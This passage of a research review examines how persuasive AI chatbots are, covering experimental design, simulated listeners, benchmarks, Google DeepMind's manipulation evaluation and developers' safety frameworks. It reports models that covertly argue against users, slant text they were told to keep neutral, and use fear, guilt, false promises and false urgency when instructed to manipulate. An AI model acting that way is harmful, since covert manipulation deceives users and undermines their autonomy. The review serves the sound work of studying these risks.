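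The cost of reaching people takes away much of AI's price advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that AI costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional methods. With a million dollars, a campaign could persuade about 14,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than one would expect when a chatbot conversation costs a few pence. The estimate assumes that the campaign can find enough people willing to talk to a chatbot.

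In their research on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person. A mediocre message can therefore have more influence than an excellent one if far more people see it.

#### Competing messages

Voters also hear from the other side. If one chatbot moves Daniel 10 points towards supporting the speed limit and another moves him 10 points away, he may end up where he started. A conversation can also replace another influence. If he talks to a chatbot instead of watching an advertisement that would have moved him 3 points in the same direction, the chatbot moves him only 7 points further than the advertisement would have.

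Recent elections are consistent with Simon's argument but weak evidence for it. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) argues that the large effects people predicted from generative AI in the 2024 elections did not appear, and that traditional sources of influence mattered much more. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that political groups spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, mostly for Republicans, and that the Democrats won by a landslide. But the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Many of the advertisements also showed altered or absurd scenes, so we can learn little from them about chatbots that argue from evidence.

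CNA's report gives a clearer example of the attention problem. The network analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles, so few real voters saw their posts, however persuasive they were.

#### Chatbots that people already consult

Getting people's attention is less of an obstacle when they come to the chatbot themselves. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now use chatbots to look up information about elections. A company that wanted to influence them could change how its assistant answers, without needing to buy advertisements or send text messages.

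Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people in three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

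Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, these effects are about 1 point and 9 points. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

This is the best evidence for Simon's view, because the secret chatbot held its users' attention for two months, yet it had very little effect. The topic may not have come up often, since people mostly ask chatbots about other things. The effect of the open conversation probably also had less time to wear off before the researchers measured it. Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

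The result leaves some room for concern. A study of this size could barely distinguish an effect of 0.034 standard deviations from zero, but if the effect is real, a shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million users would amount to a million people. The users in this experiment also had a view for the chatbot to argue against. An assistant might have more influence on people who ask for advice, since they often haven't made up their minds.

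AI can also affect what people read without talking to them about politics. Researchers at Oxford asked language models to improve social media posts on contested topics, and the models shifted the posts' positions even when told to preserve the meaning. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, several models shifted posts in similar directions, such as towards gun control and against the death penalty. Biases in the same direction would not cancel out as rival campaigns might, and in simulations based on real social networks, they gradually changed opinion across a community. The researchers observed the change in the posts directly, but the change in opinion depends on the simulation's assumptions about how readers respond. Kalla's small effect is a reason to check those assumptions on real people.

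## How to measure influence that works through existing beliefs

A chatbot can persuade people without using anything they already believe, so an experiment on fit needs more groups than an experiment on persuasion. Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI can win support for lower speed limits by building on what each resident of a town thinks about traffic. They could proceed like this:

1. A week before the conversations, residents rate their support for a lower limit from 0 to 100. They also rate beliefs and values that might bear on it, such as how likely it is that most of the traffic comes from drivers avoiding the lights.
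2. A computer randomly assigns each resident to one of four groups. One group chats with an AI about something unrelated. The other three talk about the speed limit with the same model, which has the same instruction to persuade them. The generic chatbot knows nothing about the resident, the matched chatbot sees the resident's answers and builds on them, and the actively mismatched chatbot argues from values the resident rejects.
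3. Straight afterwards, everyone answers the same questions again. They can also do something that costs them time or money, such as writing to the council or donating part of their payment to a road safety group.
4. One month and six months later, the researchers ask everyone again, including people who left the chat early.

The three persuasive chatbots should write about the same amount and make about the same number of factual claims. Otherwise the matched chatbot might do better just because a prompt full of personal details leads it to write more.

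The generic chatbot can still learn about a resident during the conversation, so comparing it with the matched one measures only the benefit of knowing about the resident in advance. To measure the full effect of matching arguments to a resident's beliefs, the researchers could have both chatbots write their arguments before the conversation starts.

Suppose average support ends at 50 in the group that talked about something else, 58 with the generic chatbot, 58.5 with the matched one and 55 with the mismatched one.

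| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Generic minus no persuasion | 8 | Persuasion |
| Matched minus generic | 0.5 | Benefit of fit |
| Generic minus mismatched | 3 | Harm of mismatch |
| Matched minus mismatched | 3.5 | Benefit and harm together |

Researchers who left out the generic chatbot would report a matching effect of 3.5 points, although matching adds only 0.5 points to an ordinary argument. Experiments with human-written messages have the same problem when they lack a neutral version.

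If the matched chatbot did much better than the generic one, a fifth group would help explain why. Its chatbot would receive another resident's answers and treat them as the listener's own. Any personal profile might make a model write more vividly. If a stranger's profile worked as well as the listener's own, the matched chatbot's advantage couldn't come from fitting its arguments to the listener's beliefs.

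### How many people the experiment needs

An experiment has 80% power for a difference of a given size if it would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

SD is the standard deviation, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 0.5-point difference takes about 39,200 people per group.

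People differ in their support for the limit before anyone talks to them, and the researchers can remove much of this variation by adjusting for the first rating. If the first and final ratings have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the number of people needed in each group by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, this factor is 0.36, which cuts the number to about 14,100.

Only the generic and matched groups need to be that big. With 14,100 people in the generic group, about 200 in the mismatched group would be enough to detect its 3-point disadvantage.

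With 300 people per group, the experiment would have 80% power only for differences of at least 5.7 points, or 3.4 with the adjustment. A null result at that size is therefore evidence against a large benefit of fit, but provides almost no evidence for or against a benefit of half a point.

Persistence is even harder to measure. In the UK chatbot experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the same share of the fit benefit remained, the researchers would be trying to detect an effect of 0.2 points. They would need about 88,000 people per group even with the adjustment, and some wouldn't return for the follow-up.

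### Errors that a large sample doesn't remove

More participants make an estimate more precise but don't help if researchers measure the wrong thing. Ratings of how persuasive a message is, for example, are a poor substitute for measuring opinions about the limit. Daniel may give a matched message a high rating just because it mentions his street.

Participants may guess the study's aim and give the answers they think the researchers want. This is a particular problem when comparing the generic chatbot with an unrelated chat, because only the generic group has heard arguments for the limit. Comparing the matched and generic chatbots is safer because both groups have heard such arguments, unless the matched chatbot's personal remarks reveal the aim.

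A cover story can help by hiding a study's purpose from participants. Akbulut and colleagues, in their experiments on manipulation, told some participants they were testing an investment platform and others a health platform. Afterwards the researchers explained the truth in a video and a text, followed by a compulsory quiz. They also let people spend part of their bonus in line with their final view. Few people would give up money just to please a researcher, though some might if the sum is small.

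Drop-out can make matching appear to help when it has no effect. Suppose the matched and generic groups each have 100 people and would both average 58 if everyone stayed. Ten people in the matched group, who all rate the limit at 30, leave because they find it creepy that the chatbot knows so much about them. The remaining 90 average 61.1, so the matched chatbot appears to be 3.1 points better. To avoid this, the researchers should ask people who quit for a final rating and count them in their original group. If they can't reach everyone who quit, they can check whether the result holds when they assume the missing people kept their first opinion.

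### Following a belief through the conversation

Measuring support only before and after a conversation also doesn't show how support changed during it. Daniel's support might jump from 40 to 70 after one argument and fall back to 50 when he thinks of an objection, while his neighbour's climbs steadily from 40 to 50. Both end 10 points higher, but a persuader would learn different things from the two conversations.

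In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that randomised experiments with before-and-after surveys are essential but not enough. What a person writes changes what the chatbot writes next, so no two participants receive quite the same treatment. In transcripts of Costello, Pennycook and Rand's conversations about conspiracy theories, they found that some people resisted because they thought the chatbot was naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure what people think of the chatbot before and during the conversation. This matters for fit too, since Daniel may dismiss an argument that fits his beliefs perfectly if he thinks the chatbot believes whatever the council publishes.

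*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes PersuasionTrace, a method for recording how beliefs change during a conversation. The researchers had GPT-5 argue with Americans about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid." Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end.

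The researchers sorted 84 of these records by shape and found two patterns. In one group of 44 people, opinions barely moved and ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. In the other group of 40, opinions moved a long way early on, drifted partway back and ended about 44 points closer. The average across both groups is 23 points, but few people's opinions shifted by close to that amount.

With more data, these two groups might turn out to be the ends of a continuous range rather than separate types of people. The sorting method divides any set of records into as many groups as the researchers choose, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their groups differ mainly in how far people moved.

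Part of the movement could also come from how GPT-5's side was assigned. It argued for the claim when the person's first rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. Someone who happened to give an unusually low first rating would probably have given a higher one next time anyway, which would look like persuasion. A control group that discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats, should show how large this effect is. But the published totals imply that this group had only nine people, so its estimate is very rough.

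The repeated questions may also affect the answers. People who have just written down 40 may stick to it to look consistent. Researchers could test this by asking half the participants after every message and the other half only at the beginning and end.

Moore and colleagues also used a language model to rate how far each message relied on logic, emotion or authority. Greater reliance on authority was associated with less persuasion, both among 32 of their own participants and in the debates that Salvi and colleagues had recorded. GPT-5 may have appealed to authority more often with people who were already resisting, so this association doesn't show that such appeals backfire.

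### Why linked beliefs are a more direct test

Ratings after every message show when Daniel changed his mind, but not which of his beliefs the argument relied on. To learn that, researchers also need to ask about those beliefs. Moore and colleagues studied 76 people and one claim, measuring each related belief before and after the conversation. They used the answers to evaluate simulated listeners, but a similar survey could also test how well an argument fits a listener's existing beliefs.

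According to the formula for linked beliefs, the argument about the detour should raise support most among people who are sure that drivers are avoiding the lights. The argument should also change what people think would follow if drivers were avoiding the lights. If Daniel changes his mind only because he likes Ruth, there is no reason to expect his answers to follow this pattern.

Comparing a chatbot matched to the listener with a generic one can entirely miss influence that works through existing beliefs, because a generic chatbot that presents several arguments may give every listener one that suits them.

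Suppose half the residents think the traffic comes from drivers avoiding the lights and the other half blame delivery vans. The researchers randomly give each resident an argument built on one of these two beliefs. If fit matters, each argument should work better on residents who already hold the belief it builds on. Using two arguments also helps distinguish this effect from one group being easier to persuade in general, which would make both arguments work better on that group.

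This experiment could be much smaller than the one with four groups, which needs 14,100 people. If an argument raises support by 12 points among people who accept its premise and by 4 points among the rest, about 55 people per argument would give 80% power after adjusting for first ratings. If the increases were 9 and 7 points, the experiment would need about 880 people per argument. The smaller sample is enough only if accepting the premise makes a large difference to the argument's effect.

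Two problems remain. Asking people about related beliefs can make those beliefs more consistent, as in McGuire's Socratic effect, so the researchers should ask well in advance and skip the questions for a randomly chosen group. People may also accept a conclusion first and adjust their reasons afterwards. Asking them to rate their beliefs after every message would help, because if a related belief changes only after they accept the conclusion, that change can't have led them to accept it. An earlier change might have, although something else the chatbot wrote could have caused both changes.

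### Simulated listeners

Because experiments on people are slow and expensive, many researchers test persuasive AI on simulated listeners. Typically, they give one language model a description of a person to play and use another to score how well the persuader did. They can then reset the listener to exactly the same starting point and try a different argument, which is impossible with a real person.

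The method works only if the simulated listener changes its mind for the same reasons as a person. Moore and colleagues tested this with a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. Ordinary LLM listeners moved further after this repetition than after GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, the listener moved 89 points after the repetition and 0.3 points after real arguments.

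Such errors can reverse a ranking of persuaders. Moore and colleagues compared the repetitive persuader with five advanced models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The repetitive persuader came second of the six against an ordinary LLM listener, and first against an LLM whose prompt described how the relevant beliefs were connected. A developer who trained a chatbot against either listener might teach it to repeat itself.

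#### A listener with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues built an alternative around a Bayesian network. For the claim about social media, for example, the network might include the belief that short videos reduce people's attention span. The listener processes each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate points and marks which beliefs each one concerns, how relevant it is and whether it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
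2. A program raises or lowers the probabilities in the network, by more when a point is relevant and suits the kind of argument this listener responds to.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

The repetitive persuader came last against this listener. How far the listener moved also depended less on whether the persuader argued for or against a claim. The average gap between the two directions was about 8 points, compared with 15 for the ordinary LLM listener and 24 for the one that had the network described in its prompt.

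GPT-5.4 then read 50 conversations of each kind, along with the belief ratings, and scored how human the listener seemed from 0 to 100. The Bayesian-network listener averaged 81.3 and real people 80.0. The ordinary LLM listener averaged 64.7 and the one with the network in its prompt 64.2. The last two scores suggest that a separate program has to keep track of the beliefs, because describing them to a language model isn't enough.

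A score of 81 against 80 doesn't show that the listener behaves like a person, because the judge was a language model and its scores depend on its own assumptions about people. The survey of related beliefs was a harder test. Moore and colleagues matched simulated listeners with people who had started from similar beliefs and measured how far apart their beliefs were at the end. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian-network listener and 0.145 for each of the other two simulated listeners. Using another person with similar starting beliefs instead gave an error of 0.151.

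A simulated listener that always gives a typical answer will usually be closer to a person than another person is, because people differ from the average in different ways. The simulated listeners' closer match here therefore doesn't show that they are more humanlike than real people. The three simulated listeners were also nearly tied in this test, which Moore and colleagues call a pilot, so it provides little evidence that the Bayesian network predicts real changes of belief better than the other two.

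#### Benchmarks with personal profiles

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on simulated clients with hidden profiles. The clients debated opinions from r/ChangeMyView, asked for psychological help or received everyday requests, such as driving a friend to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the clients and scored the results. When the tested models could see the client's profile, their persuasion scores rose by 18.24% on average.

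That relative gain isn't comparable to the roughly 5% in the UK experiments with real people, although it is much larger. Han and colleagues used a judge's nine-point scale, on which percentages mean little. More importantly, the profile is the text that tells the client how to behave, so a persuader that can see it has a more complete description of the client than any profile gives of Daniel.

Some of the gain may not come from fit to the listener. In debates, the correct profile raised DeepSeek-v3.2's score as a persuader from 4.81 to 5.87. A profile chosen to be as unlike the client's as possible raised it to 5.17, about a third of that improvement. The wrong profile helped a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, less.

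Han and colleagues made two checks against real people. In the first, the judge scored real Reddit debates on whether the poster had changed their mind. Given one debate where the poster had and one where they hadn't, its scores would put the two in the right order 96% of the time. In the second, the simulated client wrote the poster's last reply, and the figure fell to 67%, where guessing would give 50%, which suggests that predicting whether someone will change their mind is much harder than recognising that they have.

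In the other check, five people wrote profiles of themselves and debated with a persuader, and simulated versions of them debated with it too. The judge's scores for the real and simulated conversations correlated at 0.45 to 0.50. This is encouraging for such a small study, but the judge scored both sets, so it doesn't show that the simulation predicted what the five people came to believe.

*A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) comes closer to the idea of fit, because its 1,000 simulated people have experiences that explain their views. In one example, two people think camping is exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. Promising a better tent addresses only the first person's reason. A profile that listed only their shared belief and desire would not show this difference.

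DeepSeek played the persuader throughout, using three methods. The researchers changed the model that played the listener and judged success.

| Listener and judge | Plain prompt | Infers beliefs and desires | Tracks the listener's stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 19.5% | 21.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.2% | 34.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 10.0% |

The three methods ranked in the same order each time, so the ranking may be fairly robust. But the success rate of a single method varied about fivefold with the choice of model, even with the same personas. We therefore can't use any of these percentages to estimate how many people the persuader would convince. The listener and judge also changed together, so the differences could come from stubborn listeners or strict judges.

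Giving the listeners full backgrounds instead of a basic identity and opinion raised the average number of personal reasons they used per conversation from 2.1 to 4.1. Three graduate students also found these reasons easier to recognise than those in an earlier benchmark. But the students were judging whether the conversations seemed realistic, and nobody checked whether a real person with the same history would have changed their mind.

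Simulations can help test whether a model can infer someone's reasons from a conversation, and can weed out weak methods before a trial with people. They can't establish the size of an effect on people, and may overestimate or underestimate it. Ordinary LLM listeners were persuaded by repetition. In the earlier game with three proposals, o3 persuaded most real people with messages that would rarely have worked on the rational program. Simulated users may also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

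### Google DeepMind's evaluation of harmful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues evaluated Gemini 3 Pro with real people in Britain (3,590), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762). The evaluation covered three subject areas and measured what people did as well as what they believed.

| Subject | Decision | Commitment in principle | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus |
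| Finance | Divide imaginary savings between a safe and a risky fund | Talk to a financial adviser | Invest part of a bonus |
| Health | Choose between two invented food supplements | Consult a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial |

The researchers randomly assigned people to the one-sided information cards, a model instructed to manipulate, or the same model instructed instead not to deceive anyone. None of the groups tested personalization, so the evaluation measures persuasion and manipulation but doesn't isolate the effect of fitting a message to the listener's existing beliefs.

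The study distinguished propensity, which is how often the model manipulates, from efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. A model that tries to manipulate 30% of its users and succeeds with 5% of those affects 1.5% of users. One that tries to manipulate 5% and succeeds with 40% of those affects 2%, despite trying less often.

A language model checked replies in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency, to measure the tested model's propensity to use them. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

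More manipulation did not reliably make the model more successful. On public policy, both versions of the model outperformed the cards on three of the four measures, with no significant difference between the versions. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a view people already held, but not at reversing a view or getting people to invest their bonus. In health, the manipulative version reversed more views than the other version or the cards did. The version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing view about the supplements.

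The health result may be due more to the cards than to the model. Akbulut and colleagues presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, and they worked unusually well. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, possibly because of its safety training.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These are only correlations. The model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

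Results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves on health and public policy, though fewer of them strengthened their views. But these comparisons combined the experimental groups within each country, so they could reflect national differences in how readily people sign petitions or spend a bonus rather than in the AI's influence.

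### How developers' safety frameworks treat manipulation

Large AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. In its summary of the Gemini evaluation, Google DeepMind (2026) describes the addition as a separate step to help it track models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour.

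The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a "critical capability level" for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, to the point where additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would need to make a documented case that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The framework recommends moderately strong protection against theft of the model. It argues that the drawbacks of stricter measures would outweigh their benefits, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Google calls this level exploratory and may change it substantially.

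OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, and persuasion is no longer one of them. When OpenAI published this version, it said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who thought the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI thought it was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

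OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Anthropic makes a similar division. The capability thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not persuasion. The policy mentions manipulation only because a developer arguing that its models won't commit sabotage may need to show that they aren't inclined to manipulate. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet regulatory requirements, covers harmful manipulation.

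OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for influence campaigns, because a company can look for suspicious accounts, while an experiment can't show who will misuse a model. But monitoring only shows what an account sends. It doesn't show whether readers change their minds, and it may miss an ordinary assistant that quietly favours one side. Measuring the effect on people's views requires a control group.

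Google's definition would also need to specify numbers before an experiment could show that a model had met it. In the comparison with expert persuaders, AI initially moved opinions by 12.9 points, but only 1.9 points of that change remained five to ten months later. Whether the change counts as "substantial" depends on when researchers measure it and what people did in the meantime.
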